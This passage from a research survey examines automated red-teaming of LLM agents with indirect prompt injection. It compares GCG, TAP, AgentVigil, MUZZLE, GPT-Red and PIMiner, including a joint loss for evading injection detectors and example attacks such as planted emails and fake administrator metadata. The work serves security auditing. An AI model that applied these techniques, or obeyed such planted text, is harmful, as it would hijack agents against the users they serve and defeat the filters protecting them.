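Hofer and colleagues used the 80 AgentDojo scenarios mentioned earlier. They searched for texts suited to a single scenario and for texts meant to work on any task. The main open model was Qwen3-4B, with about four billion parameters. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) as a share of runs.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, one scenario | Qwen3-4B, any task | GPT-5, one scenario | GPT-5, any task |
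|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 23.0% | 24.1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| TAP with GPT-5 as attacker model | 44.6% | 45.2% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| TAP with GPT-5-mini as attacker model | 36.6% | 10.7% | 2.8% | 0.4% |

On Qwen3-4B, TAP with the stronger attacker model did almost twice as well as GCG, and its search took about 0.6 hours per scenario instead of 1.5. GCG needs the target model's weights, so it cannot run on GPT-5, and its GPT-5 figures come from texts developed on open models.

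In a further test, Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradient in GCG with random choices of which tokens to swap and left everything else the same. On two of the four AgentDojo environments, the random version reached an attack success rate (ASR) of about 33%, against about 25% for the original. The gradient, which is the main thing GCG needs the weights for, added no measurable benefit. The random version still needs token probabilities because it compares candidates by their loss.

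These results don't show that black-box methods always win. The direct comparison covers only one small model, because Hofer and colleagues could not run TAP on the other open model, Gemma3-4B. In the office environment, with email, calendar and files, GCG's texts for any task did at least as well as TAP's. Hofer and colleagues attribute GCG's weakness to unstable optimisation at a practical amount of computing, so a longer or better search might do more with the same access. TAP's lead depends on a capable attacker model. When GPT-5-mini wrote the texts meant for any task, TAP fell well below GCG. GPT-5-mini often refused, and sometimes it wrote a text that warned the agent not to trust that text. A tester without weights can make up for them with a strong language model, provided that model agrees to write attacks.

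### How 5% of runs became 30% of scenarios

Hofer and colleagues report that TAP's texts for any task had an attack success rate of 4.7% against GPT-5 but succeeded in 30% of scenarios within four attempts. These results look inconsistent at first, because four attempts with an average success rate of 4.7% can produce a success in at most 4 × 4.7% = 18.8% of scenarios.

Each of the four attempts per scenario was a complete search that produced its own text. Hofer and colleagues then ran each text six times, so every scenario had 4 × 6 = 24 runs. The attack success rate (ASR) is the average over all runs. The 30% makes sense if it counts every scenario in which at least one of the 24 runs succeeded.

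On this reading, about 90 of the 1,920 runs against GPT-5 succeeded. These successes were in 24 of the 80 scenarios, with roughly four in every 24 runs for each affected scenario. The texts written for one scenario had almost the same attack success rate, 4.5%, but their successes were in only about 14% of scenarios, with roughly eight in every 24 runs for each. GPT-5 resisted about 95% of the runs in both cases, but an attacker who could try 24 times would still have succeeded at least once in up to 30% of the scenarios.

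### Practising on an open model

An outsider who lacks a commercial model's weights could develop an attack on an open model and hope it transfers. This used to work well for jailbreaks. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a white-box method on an open model.

Hofer and colleagues tested the same approach for planted text, taking GCG texts that had worked on Qwen3-4B in 20 scenarios and trying them on seven other models. On the original model, the ASR was 61% for single-scenario texts and 48% for texts meant for any task. On larger Qwen models it was between 22% and 36%, and on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was below 2%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash it reached 7.7%, but only for the texts meant for any task. The largest Qwen model was still fairly vulnerable, so size alone does not explain the difference. The texts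 seem to exploit something that models from the same family share.

All these texts came from GCG and a single small model. Texts in ordinary language may transfer better. Wang and colleagues tried AgentVigil's texts on an experimental version of Gemini 2 Flash, which they had not used in the search, and reached an ASR of 67%. But readable texts can also fail to transfer. Hofer and colleagues cite 95 attacks from the public competition that worked on a Qwen model but failed on every closed model.

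TAP often succeeded against Qwen3-4B on the first try with a crude claim of authority. Such claims mostly failed against GPT-5, where the texts that worked looked like a normal part of the document or a step the user's task required. A tester who practises on a weak open model may learn attacks that don't work on the real target and conclude too early that the target is safe.

### Breaking defences with full access

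The best evidence for the value of full access comes from Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defences, including warnings in the prompt, paraphrasing of the data, extra training of the model and filters on tool outputs. Their attacker could see all the prompts and the weights of both the agent's model and any detector.

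For each defence they adapted GCG or a related method. Against a detector, for example, the search had to deceive two models at once, so they minimised a combined loss:

L_joint = α L_attack + (1 − α) L_detect

L_attack falls as the agent becomes more likely to call the attacker's tool, and L_detect falls as the detector becomes more likely to classify the text as harmless. α sets the balance between them. Before this optimisation, a detector trained to recognise injections flagged 61% of attacks. Afterwards it flagged 1% of attacks on one agent and 10% of attacks on the other.

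The agents ran on Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, two small open models. With no defence, ordinary attacks succeeded in 56% of the 100 test cases against the Vicuna agent and in 9% against the Llama agent, so a tester with only those attacks would have considered the Llama agent fairly safe. Most defences lowered these rates, but the adapted attacks succeeded in more than 50% of cases against every defence on both agents.

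The test was easier than AgentDojo because it used InjecAgent, which places the planted text directly in a tool output, and examined only the agent's next one or two outputs. The optimised texts mainly affected the first output. In attacks that had to collect private data and then send it, they did little to improve the sending step. Zhan and colleagues also did not compare their attacks with a black-box one, so their results show that adapting to a defence matters, but not that it requires access to the model's weights.

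Nasr and colleagues later broke some of the same defences without gradients. One of these defences repeats the user's request after each tool output to keep the model on task. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against a similar defence as little as 1% of the time, but a search in which a language model kept rewriting the attack text succeeded more than 95% of the time. A similar search succeeded in more than 90% of cases against the detector that Zhan and colleagues had used, though here the attacker could see the detector's confidence score, which a company would normally hide. Nasr and colleagues found gradient methods unreliable across the 12 defences they studied, and they generally recommend attacks that work directly on text.

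They also assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power and unlimited attempts. An outsider with an ordinary account has neither, and the company can suspend the account at any time. People can do well with less. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the more than 500 entrants in a contest collectively succeeded in all of them.

### What access is worth

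Casper and colleagues claim that white-box attacks are generally more effective and efficient than black-box ones. They recognise that gradients are harder to use on text than on images, and that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones. For attacks that plant text in the data an agent reads, the evidence so far mostly favours black-box methods. Wallace and colleagues built OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, to work by sending queries, even though OpenAI has the weights of its own models.

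The model's weights are still worth having when a company offers them. A tester who has them can use every black-box method and can also combine these with gradient methods, by starting a gradient search from a text that already partly works. Gradient methods also find gibberish strings that cause failures but that people and language models are unlikely to write, so a tester who never looks for such strings cannot say whether the agent resists them.

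Access to a model's internals matters more once the search for attacks is over. As Casper and colleagues point out, black-box tests can show that a flaw exists by triggering it, but no finite number of failed attacks can prove that there is none. Studying how a model computes its outputs could in principle provide evidence that some kind of failure cannot happen. That is a reason to develop the methods, but researchers have so far managed such thorough analysis only for simple tasks, so auditors can't yet offer it as a service.

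A more immediate benefit of being able to run the filter and the model separately is that a tester can tell the developer which of them failed. An outsider can give the developer only the attack text that worked, and training the model on that text may not fix the cause.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides evidence about the actual system and works with any design. This is an advantage with agents because the weights describe only the backbone model. A tester with only the weights would not know how the scaffold trims a web page or which filter processes it first. Casper and colleagues call access to code, documentation, deployment details and the results of a company's own tests "outside-the-box" access. For an agent, this would include the system prompt and the design of the filters.

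Companies could grant much of this access without giving up control of the model's weights. Casper and colleagues suggest interfaces that let auditors run computations on a model they cannot copy, secure rooms at the company's offices, and confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing. These measures would help invited auditors but do little for an independent researcher with a customer account, who would gain more from the company's promise not to close the account.

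On present evidence, an auditor who wants to find working injections should ask for full transcripts, the agent's design and permission to make many attempts before asking for the model's weights. The case for insisting on the weights is stronger when the auditor must explain why an attack works or look for attacks that no one would write by hand.

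## Searching for failures when the only feedback is success or failure

To improve an attack text by trial and error, a tester has to know which of two failed texts came closer to working, but outsiders often cannot tell. Wang and colleagues assume an outsider who learns only whether each attack succeeded, and each test requires a complete run of the agent.

### How little a failed run reveals

Suppose a planted text works in one run out of 200, and the tester rewrites it so that it works in one run out of 50. If the tester runs each version 20 times, there is about a 60% chance that neither version succeeds. The tester would then see no difference between them and may well discard the better one. Token probabilities could reveal the improvement even if every run failed.

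The average information in a yes-or-no result, measured in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the chance of success. When p is 50%, each run yields one bit. When p is 1%, a run yields about 0.08 bits, because the tester could have predicted the failure. Testers therefore learn least per run from the agents that resist best.

Complete runs are also expensive. In 2024, running one AgentDojo scenario cost about six cents. At that price, a complete run for each of the roughly 205,000 texts in one of Hofer and colleagues' GCG searches would cost more than $11,000 for a single scenario.

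Wang and colleagues warn that a search with feedback this sparse can turn into random guessing. Their method, AgentVigil, partly avoids this by testing each text on many scenarios and combining the yes-or-no results into a success rate. A text that succeeds in 12 of 35 scenarios has a success rate of 34%, which the tester can compare with another text's 29%. The tester needs a benchmark or a private copy of the agent to run this many scenarios, because an attack on a single victim gives only one result.

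### How AgentVigil searches

AgentVigil, first posted in May 2025 as AgentXploit, adapts fuzzing, a software testing method that looks for bugs by feeding a program many automatically generated inputs, without needing to see its code. AgentVigil keeps a pool of attack texts, called seeds. It repeatedly picks a seed, rewrites it, plants the new text in the agent's data, runs the agent, scores the new text and adds it to the pool.

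The first seeds come from templates that Wang and colleagues collected from earlier research, online sources and people's rules of thumb. Some ask the model to play a role, some imitate the markers that separate parts of a prompt, and some disguise the request to get past filters. Each template has blanks for details such as the attacker's goal, the user's task and the name of the agent's model. An attacker who doesn't know the task or the model would have to guess them.

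In these experiments, a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrites the seeds. It can shorten a seed, expand it with more context, rephrase it, combine it with another seed, or write a new text in a similar style with different content. AgentVigil chooses among these five operations at random, whereas TAP bases its rewriting on how earlier texts failed.

The score of a new text has two parts:

score = k/n + λ · m/n

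Here n is the number of scenarios in which AgentVigil tests the text, k is the number in which the text succeeds, and m is the number of those successes in scenarios that no earlier text had broken. The weight λ sets how much extra these new successes count. If λ is 0.5 and n is 20, a text that succeeds in eight scenarios, three of them newly broken, scores 0.4 + 0.075 = 0.475. That is higher than the 0.45 for a text that succeeds in nine scenarios that earlier texts had already broken. Without the bonus, the search might settle on many similar texts that all break the same easy scenarios.

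Fuzzers for ordinary software often give a similar bonus to inputs that make the program execute code no earlier input had reached. An outsider cannot see which code an agent executes, so AgentVigil counts scenarios instead.

### Choosing which text to rewrite

The search has to divide a small number of attempts between seeds that have done well and seeds it has hardly explored. It may miss a better family of texts if it always rewrites the best seed, but spreading its attempts evenly wastes most of them on weak seeds.

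AgentVigil decides with a version of UCB1, short for Upper Confidence Bound 1, a rule from 2002 for a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. For each seed i it computes

U_i = s_i + c √( ln(V + 1) / (v_i + ε) )

and rewrites the seed with the highest value, or combines the top two. Here s_i is the seed's score. The number of visits, v_i, counts the tested texts that descend from the seed, and V is the total number of visits to all seeds. The weight c determines how strongly the rule favours neglected seeds, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

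Take a pool of two seeds with c = 0.5. One has a score of 0.6 and 20 visits, and the other has a score of 0.4 and 2 visits, so V is 22. Ignoring the tiny ε, their values are

0.6 + 0.5 √(ln 23 / 20) ≈ 0.80

0.4 + 0.5 √(ln 23 / 2) ≈ 1.03

The rule picks the weaker seed because the search has barely explored it. If we ignore the new texts, four more rewrites of that seed would lower its value to about 0.77, and the search would return to the stronger seed.

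Wang and colleagues describe the selection as based on Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs, because AgentVigil stores the seeds as a family tree. When it tests a new text, it adds a visit to every ancestor, so a heavily explored family gradually loses its bonus, but the ancestors' scores stay the same. The mathematical guarantees for UCB1 do not carry over, because a seed's score comes from one round of testing, whereas in the gambler's problem every pull of a machine makes the estimate of its payout more accurate. A seed that scores high because of a lucky sample of scenarios therefore keeps that score.

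The searches were also short. On AgentDojo, AgentVigil wrote 30 new texts, three in each of ten rounds, so a seed with 20 visits would have taken up most of the search. If ε is very small and new seeds start with no visits, every seed that the search has not yet rewritten gets a very large bonus, so the rule in effect picks the best-scoring seed among those.

### What AgentVigil achieved on the models of its time

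Wang and colleagues ran the AgentDojo search on 142 scenarios against an agent built on an early version of OpenAI's o3-mini. They tested each new text on a random quarter of the user tasks and attacker goals, for a total of at most about 1,100 runs, not counting runs for the templates. AgentDojo's handwritten attacks succeeded in 38% of the scenarios. The starting templates alone reached 63%, and the search raised this to 71%. So about three quarters of the improvement over the handwritten attacks came from collecting better templates before the search began.

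On VWA-adv, the benchmark in which web agents read a planted item, the search generated 100 new texts for 99 scenarios against a GPT-4o agent. The handwritten attacks succeeded 36% of the time and the templates 54%. The published paper reports the final success rate as 70% in its abstract and main text but 60% in two tables, without explaining the difference. The search improved on the templates by either 16 or 6 percentage points, depending on which figure is right.

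The breakdown by type of attack fits an overall success rate of 70% better than one of 60%. AgentVigil succeeded in 82% of the scenarios that aimed to mislead the agent about an item and in 58% of those that aimed to change what it did. For the overall rate to be 60%, more than nine in ten scenarios would have to be of the second type. The handwritten attacks never succeeded on that type, so they could not have reached 36% overall with such a mix. The two figures may differ because 70% counts every text the search produced, while 60% covers only the five best, which Wang and colleagues selected for their later tests.

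The table shows how well the selected texts worked on other backbone models in the same scenarios used for the search. AgentVigil searched only against o3-mini on AgentDojo and GPT-4o on VWA-adv, so the other results measure transfer.

| Agent's model | AgentDojo, handwritten | AgentDojo, AgentVigil | VWA-adv, handwritten | VWA-adv, AgentVigil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 38% | 71% | – | – |
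| GPT-4o | 22% | 22% | 36% | 60% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 49% | 8% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12% | 3% | 47% | 31% |
| Gemini 2 Flash (experimental) | – | – | 49% | 67% |

On 173 AgentDojo scenarios that the search had not used, the texts succeeded against o3-mini in 65%, compared with 34% for the handwritten attacks. A scenario counted as a success if any of the five selected texts worked, so the 65% is the success rate of an attacker who can try five different texts.

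AgentVigil's texts carried over less well to new models. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they did worse than the handwritten ones on both benchmarks. Wang and colleagues suspect that this model was more vulnerable to simpler texts. On AgentDojo, AgentVigil's texts had a 3% success rate, so a tester who tried only those would have underestimated the weakness that the handwritten attacks exposed. AgentVigil never searched against Claude, so the 3% does not show how well the method would have done with feedback from that model.

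All of these models are now old. Against GPT-5, TAP succeeded in less than 5% of runs on average even though it sees transcripts, and a search that sees only success or failure would have more trouble at such rates. AgentVigil's starting templates also succeeded more than 50% of the time, where yes-or-no feedback is most informative. We therefore don't know how well the method works when nearly every starting template fails.

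### Does the search beat random choice?

Wang and colleagues reran AgentVigil on AgentDojo with parts removed to find out which ones mattered. When they replaced their starting templates with AgentDojo's handwritten attacks, the share of scenarios broken stopped rising after about four rounds, at a lower level than with the full system. The share rose much more slowly when they kept the templates but chose seeds at random.

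The comparison with random choice shows that even a crude score can guide a search. However, Wang and colleagues removed the scoring and UCB1 together, so the experiment does not show whether UCB1 did better than always rewriting the highest-scoring seeds. The comparison of templates is clearer. A search that starts from weak texts gets few successes to learn from, and rewriting in small steps did not make up for this.

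The experiments with defences show more clearly what the search adds. One of AgentDojo's defences repeats the user's request after every tool call. AgentVigil's texts, developed without this defence, succeeded against it in only 12% of scenarios, compared with 21% for the handwritten attacks. When Wang and colleagues reran the whole search with the defence switched on, AgentVigil's success rate rose to 74%, slightly more than the 71% it had reached with no defence.

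The other defences were tested only against the old attack texts, without a new search. An injection detector cut the texts' success rate from 71% to 25%, and special markers around tool outputs cut it to 49%. On VWA-adv, a prompt telling the agent to put the user's instructions first, combined with markers around the data, cut it from 60% to 29%, below the handwritten attacks' 34%. The jump from 12% to 74% suggests that a new search could greatly raise all of these reduced rates. Yes-or-no feedback was enough to defeat a defence that the attacker knew nothing about, at least on o3-mini.

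### Finding out where an attack stopped

AgentVigil cannot identify the step at which an attack failed. *MUZZLE*, by Syros, Rose and colleagues, presents a system that can do this for web agents. The system runs the agent in a sandbox of realistic websites and records everything that passes between the scaffold and the backbone model.

MUZZLE first runs the agent on the user's task with no attack. A language model then reads the record of that run and ranks the places where an attack could be inserted by how visible they are to the agent, what privileges an attacker would need to write there, and how much text would fit. MUZZLE also has the agent carry out the attacker's goal as an ordinary task to find the steps involved, such as which menu leads to the button that deletes an account.

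Next, MUZZLE puts a placeholder in the highest-ranked place and runs the agent again to see when the placeholder reaches the model and what text surrounds it. Another language model writes candidate texts to replace the placeholder. MUZZLE tests each candidate by sending only the request that contains it to the backbone model, and keeps the candidate if the model's next response departs from the user's task. This takes much less time than a complete run, but it cannot show whether the agent would finish the attacker's task.

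MUZZLE then tests the chosen text in a complete run. A language model judges whether the agent ignored the attack, adopted the attacker's goal without completing it, or completed it. Where possible, a program also checks the website itself, for example to see whether a repository has disappeared. After a failure, the judge looks for the cause. If the text reached the model but had no effect, MUZZLE writes a different text. If the text was cut short or never reached the model, MUZZLE moves to the next place on its list.

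Syros and colleagues ran this search five times for each of 11 pairs of a user task and an attacker goal. The agent was Browser Use, an open-source web agent that ran on GPT-4o.

| Where the user's task took place | Searches | Agent adopted the goal | Completed it after the first attempt | Completed it after all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-hosting site | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| Forum | 15 | 12 | 5 | 7 |
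| Classifieds site | 15 | 11 | 3 | 5 |
| Attack leading to another site | 10 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 55 | 43 | 9 | 18 |

A yes-or-no signal does not show the gap between 43 and 18. In one set of five searches, the attacker wanted the agent to install a webhook, an automatic notification that would let an outsider eavesdrop on a code repository. The agent adopted this goal in four searches but never completed it. Syros and colleagues attribute the failure to the long form the agent had to fill in.

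Further attempts doubled completed attacks from 9 to 18, while the number of searches in which the agent adopted the goal rose only from 40 to 43. So the later attempts mainly helped the agent achieve a goal it had already adopted. Repetition without diagnosis would probably have produced some of this gain.

The choice of place mattered as much as the text. In a smaller experiment, the attacker's goal was to add an unauthorised collaborator to a repository, and MUZZLE could not revise failed attacks. When MUZZLE chose both the place and the text, the agent adopted the goal in three of five runs and completed it in two. All the other combinations failed in every run. The attacker usually couldn't change the randomly chosen places, and always using the issue's title failed because every text was too long for it. AgentVigil can't find better places, because the benchmark fixes where its texts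 go.

Syros and colleagues report 44 distinct attacks across all the models and scaffolds they tested. This equals the number of successful searches out of 100, so the attacks are not necessarily 44 separate flaws. They also compared MUZZLE with the fixed templates from WASP. MUZZLE's texts succeeded in 26 of 30 runs and WASP's in 6, but the comparison favours MUZZLE because they chose goals for which it had already found a working attack.

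Syros and colleagues call their attacker black-box because it never sees the agent's code or the model's weights. It does see the scaffold's prompts and the model's complete responses, which a customer of a commercial agent often cannot. The researchers argue that anyone can get this access by monitoring the network traffic of an agent on their own computer. That works for an open-source agent that calls a model over the internet, but if the whole agent runs on a company's servers, an outsider cannot monitor the connection between scaffold and model.

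One successful search on the forum took about 15 minutes. Running the agent took about five minutes of that, and setting up and resetting the websites took slightly longer.

### Training an attacker on the target's transcripts

A company that makes the backbone model can give its attacker even more feedback. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes a language model that attacks the agent in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. The attacker sends a proposed text to a simulator and gets back the agent's full reasoning and actions. It can revise the text several times before submitting a final version. OpenAI trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and those that earn a reward are strengthened.

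In one demonstration, OpenAI's attacker placed an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to their chief executive instead. OpenAI says the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in reports from outsiders, and that these findings led to a security update. It also says that access to the agent's hidden reasoning gives its attacker an "asymmetric advantage" over outsiders.

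GPT-Red, which Wallace and colleagues presented in July 2026, extends this approach to many kinds of agents. They trained it by self-play, in which an attacker and its targets improve together. In each round, the training software picks a task, a target model, an attacker goal and a place for the attack, such as one email or web page. GPT-Red writes a text and tries it on the target. It often sees transcripts and token probabilities, and sometimes also gets feedback from language models acting as judges. It can then edit the text or write a program that tests many variants at once.

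When GPT-Red submits its final attack, the software checks that it obeys the rules, inserts it and lets the target continue. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the target earns one if it resists and completes the user's task. Both models then learn from the result. As the targets improve, old attacks stop earning rewards, so GPT-Red has to find new ones.

In early experiments with a single target, attackers often settled on one narrow type of attack. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many targets with different weaknesses. In one run against nine fixed models, an attack that worked on one model did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to adapt to each. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's production GPT-5 series models, so few outsiders could repeat it.

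Wallace and colleagues tested whether feedback helps an attacker beyond the benefit of extra attempts. An untrained attacker model either wrote each attack independently or received the result of each attack before writing the next. For the same number of queries to the target, the attacker succeeded more often with feedback, and the gap grew with more queries. The attacker sent its messages directly to the target model, so feedback may help more or less when the attack is text planted in external data.

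### How well GPT-Red did

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on a private copy of the scenarios from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

Wallace and colleagues describe the comparison as one of average success rates. The 13% almost certainly does not count every scenario that at least one participant broke, because people in the competition broke 35% of the scenarios even on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model. Wallace and colleagues add that the result does not mean GPT-Red is better than humans in general, since people may think of scenarios or types of attack that it misses.

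Part of GPT-Red's lead comes from being able to query the target. GPT-5.5, the model from which GPT-Red was trained, did about as well as the humans when it wrote one attack without querying the target, and much better when it could query it. Training improved the results further. In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 tried to make a Codex agent leak data in ten new scenarios. They progressed at a similar pace on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

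OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its latest model at the time. In the competition's scenarios, GPT-Red's average success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. Wallace and colleagues point out that this test left out the safeguards around the model, so the rate for real attackers should be lower.

It could also be higher, because GPT-5.6 had learned to resist attacks from GPT-Red, so GPT-Red's failure to break it is weaker evidence of security than an unrelated attacker's failure would be. Wallace and colleagues partly addressed this by holding back from training the strongest half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, along with whole datasets and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. It also resisted every human attack in the competition's dataset, although the grader wrongly counted one as a success.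 But those attacks were fixed texts written against other models, and AgentVigil's second search shows how much an attacker can gain by starting again with the new target.

### Does a developer's attacker solve the outsider's problem?

Even when GPT-Red uses transcripts and token probabilities to find an attack, anyone can reuse the attack by writing the same text in the same place. A developer therefore has good reason to use every available source of feedback.

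The success rate of an attacker that can see the target's reasoning and the probability of its actions does not measure how often outsiders would find a working text. GPT-Red can rewrite a text when the target's reasoning reveals a doubt or when the harmful action becomes slightly more probable. An outsider who learns only whether an attack succeeded would have to find the same text with far less guidance. Outsiders also cannot use the result to check a company's claims, since repeating the test requires the same access. GPT-Red's usual test also does not measure whether the agent would have reached the text on its own.

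Wallace and colleagues came closer to the outsider's position when they used GPT-Red to attack a vending-machine business in OpenAI's office. An AI agent built by Andon Labs ran the business, setting prices, ordering stock and talking to customers on Slack. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation for practice, but had incomplete knowledge of the underlying model and scaffold. Its three goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to make the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

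GPT-Red achieved all three on the real system, using false metadata that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. This shows that practice with rich feedback can help an attacker succeed against an agent it knows only partly. But few outsiders would have such a good simulation. The attacker could also write to this agent directly, because it talks to customers, instead of waiting for it to open a file or web page.

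*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests a less resource-intensive way for outside attackers to practise before attacking an agent that gives little feedback. Its system, PIMiner, practises on agents whose step-by-step output it can read. After each set of attacks, a language model adds notes to a library of strategies, recording what worked, for which models and tasks, and when it failed. In the real test, PIMiner gets ten attempts per scenario and receives only the agent's final output and whether the attack succeeded. It picks up to three relevant strategies from the library and revises its attack text after each failure.

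Like Conartist, PIMiner separates practice from attack, but unlike Conartist it still gets some feedback during the attack. It broke 13 of 21 scenarios from the public competition against GPT-5.1, a model it had not practised on. Adding both the library and a memory of earlier scenarios raised the average success rate by 18 to 20% over an attacker with neither, depending on the attacker model. Querying the target models during practice cost about $20, excluding the subscription for the attacker's own model. Wang, Yin and colleagues estimate that training an attacker by reinforcement learning could instead cost more than $100 in queries to a model such as GPT-5.

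PIMiner still has some of the advantages that a benchmark gives an attacker. It has access to the user's request and the content around the injection point, and it receives reliable feedback on whether each attack worked. Even so, with ten attempts per scenario, it broke only one of the 21 scenarios on Claude Opus 4.5. The competition's participants had broken about a third of their scenarios on the same model, though with many more people and attempts. A tester who stopped after PIMiner's ten attempts would have missed most of the weaknesses that people had already found.

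## Why the variety of tasks defeats a fixed test

People ask agents for all sorts of things, and a planted text that works during one request may fail during the next. Covering this variety takes a great many runs. Suppose a tester picks 100 user tasks, 10 attacker goals and 5 injection points, and runs every combination three times because agents do not always behave the same way. One candidate text then needs

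100 × 10 × 5 × 3 = 15,000

complete runs. At AgentDojo's 2024 price of about six cents a run, that costs about $900. A search that wrote 30 candidates, as AgentVigil's did on AgentDojo, would need 450,000 runs and cost about $27,000. Every extra user task adds 150 runs per candidate, and users can always think of another task.

### How the user's task changes the attack

The task determines what the agent reads. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to request dinner money from friends who have not yet paid. The agent needs the user's note about the dinner and the payment history in Venmo, a payment app. It may also look through unrelated emails. The agent will probably read an attack that a friend writes in the description of a Venmo payment, but it will read one that a stranger emails only if it opens the inbox.

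The task also affects what counts as an attack. A company may set the amount on its own bill, so a higher bill is not an injection, but an unrelated email that changes the amount the agent pays is one.

The available tools vary too. The MetaPI system turns existing tests of agents' usefulness into injection tests. On AppWorld, a set of simulated consumer apps, the agent gets at most 20 tools that seem useful for its task. This is partly why only 15 of the 51 attacks there make the agent take an extra action, such as sending someone the user's password. The other 36 alter an action that the task already requires, such as the amount of a payment request, and these succeeded more often.

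Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, measured how much it helps an attacker to ask for something close to the user's task. In one banking scenario, the user wants to set up a recurring payment of 50. Changing the user's password is an unrelated attacker goal, and making the payment 51 is a closely related one. They tried three texts with each kind of goal on every task, and counted the task as broken by that kind if any of the three worked. Related goals broke more tasks on all seven models, both for agents and for models answering questions from a document. For Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, unrelated goals broke 3.2% of the document tasks, while related goals broke 36.7% when they aimed to make the answer wrong and 18.4% when they aimed to make it harmful. These rates don't account for how much damage each attack does, and overpaying by 1 does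 far less than losing an account. But a test with only unrelated goals would have made Meta-SecAlign look much safer than it was.

How much the user leaves open in a task also matters. *AutoDojo* sorts AgentDojo's user tasks by this and reports the attack success rate (ASR) for each group. The figures below are for undefended agents attacked with AgentDojo's fixed text.

| What the user leaves open | Example | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
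|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Change my address to the one given | 43.3% | 36.2% |
| Details of the action | Pay the bill in this file | 63.9% | 54.6% |
| The action itself | Do everything on the to-do list at this web address | 87.5% | 83.3% |

An agent that takes its instructions from a to-do list has little reason to treat an added instruction as suspect. The last group is probably small, because its rates match 21 and 20 successes out of 24 cases. But the groups rank in the same order on both models.

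An attack text that suits one task can look absurd in another. In tests by Hofer and colleagues, one attack that worked on GPT-5 put the attacker's account into what looked like the payment details of a bill the agent had been asked to pay. Another, used when the user had asked for a new calendar event, claimed that the calendar was locked until a certain file had been deleted. Neither would make sense in a hotel review. Even the success of a plain instruction with no disguise varied widely by environment. On the small model Qwen3-4B, it worked about 25% of the time in team messaging and 20% in banking, but almost never in the office and travel environments.

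### Testing on a sample

Testers usually deal with the number of cases by running each candidate text on a random sample. For AgentVigil, Wang and colleagues used a quarter of the user tasks and a quarter of the attacker goals. If they sampled the two independently, they ran each text on about one sixteenth of the 142 scenarios, or roughly nine.

The standard error of a success rate p measured on n independent scenarios is

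SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

If a text succeeds half the time, its measured success rate over nine scenarios has a standard error of about 17 percentage points, so it could easily score 33% or 67%. If "a quarter" instead meant a quarter of all the pairs, the sample size would be about 35 and the standard error about 8 points, which is still larger than many of the differences the search has to detect.

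Choosing the best of many noisy scores adds a bias. If each of the 30 new texts worked half the time, there would be a 94% chance that at least one succeeded in seven or more of its nine scenarios, a score of at least 78%. The search would then favour that text because it was lucky. Testing each text in more scenarios reduces the bias but leaves less of the budget for new texts.

Testers can correct for lucky scores by measuring the chosen texts again on scenarios that the search never used. Wang and colleagues did so. Judging by the sizes of their two sets, they seem to have halved each environment's user tasks and goals separately and then paired the halves, which gives 60 + 20 + 30 + 32 = 142 scenarios for the search and 60 + 33 + 40 + 40 = 173 for the test. If so, the test used only new user tasks and new goals, which is a harder check than new pairings of old ones.

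On o3-mini, AgentVigil's success rate was six points lower on the new scenarios. The rate for AgentDojo's handwritten attacks, which nobody had fitted to either set, was four points lower, so most of AgentVigil's drop may be because the new scenarios were harder. AgentVigil's search seems to have found texts that work on other tasks, at least in the same four environments.

### One text for many tasks

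An attacker who does not know what the user will ask can look for a text that works on many tasks at once. Hofer and colleagues collect k cases, each with its own fixed context x_fixed^(i) and desired output y*^(i), and look for the single text that does best on all of them together:

x_adv* = arg max Σᵢ P_θ( y*^(i) | C(x_fixed^(i), x_adv) ), for i = 1, …, k

This is the single-scenario formula with a sum in front. If the attacker sees only successes, AutoDojo replaces the probability with the number of cases in which the agent carried out the goal.

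In both versions, a high success rate on some tasks can hide a low one on others. A text that works 90% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the rest gets the same total as one that works 45% of the time on every task. An attacker may not care, but a tester who wants to know which tasks are at risk has to check the results for each task.

Hofer and colleagues optimised their texts on 18 cases, combining three user tasks with two attacker goals in each of three AgentDojo environments. They left out the travel environment. Each text had a beginning and an end that could be placed around any attacker goal. TAP, which uses a language model to rewrite the attacks, received the average score over the 18 cases and stopped early once 80% of them had passed a threshold.

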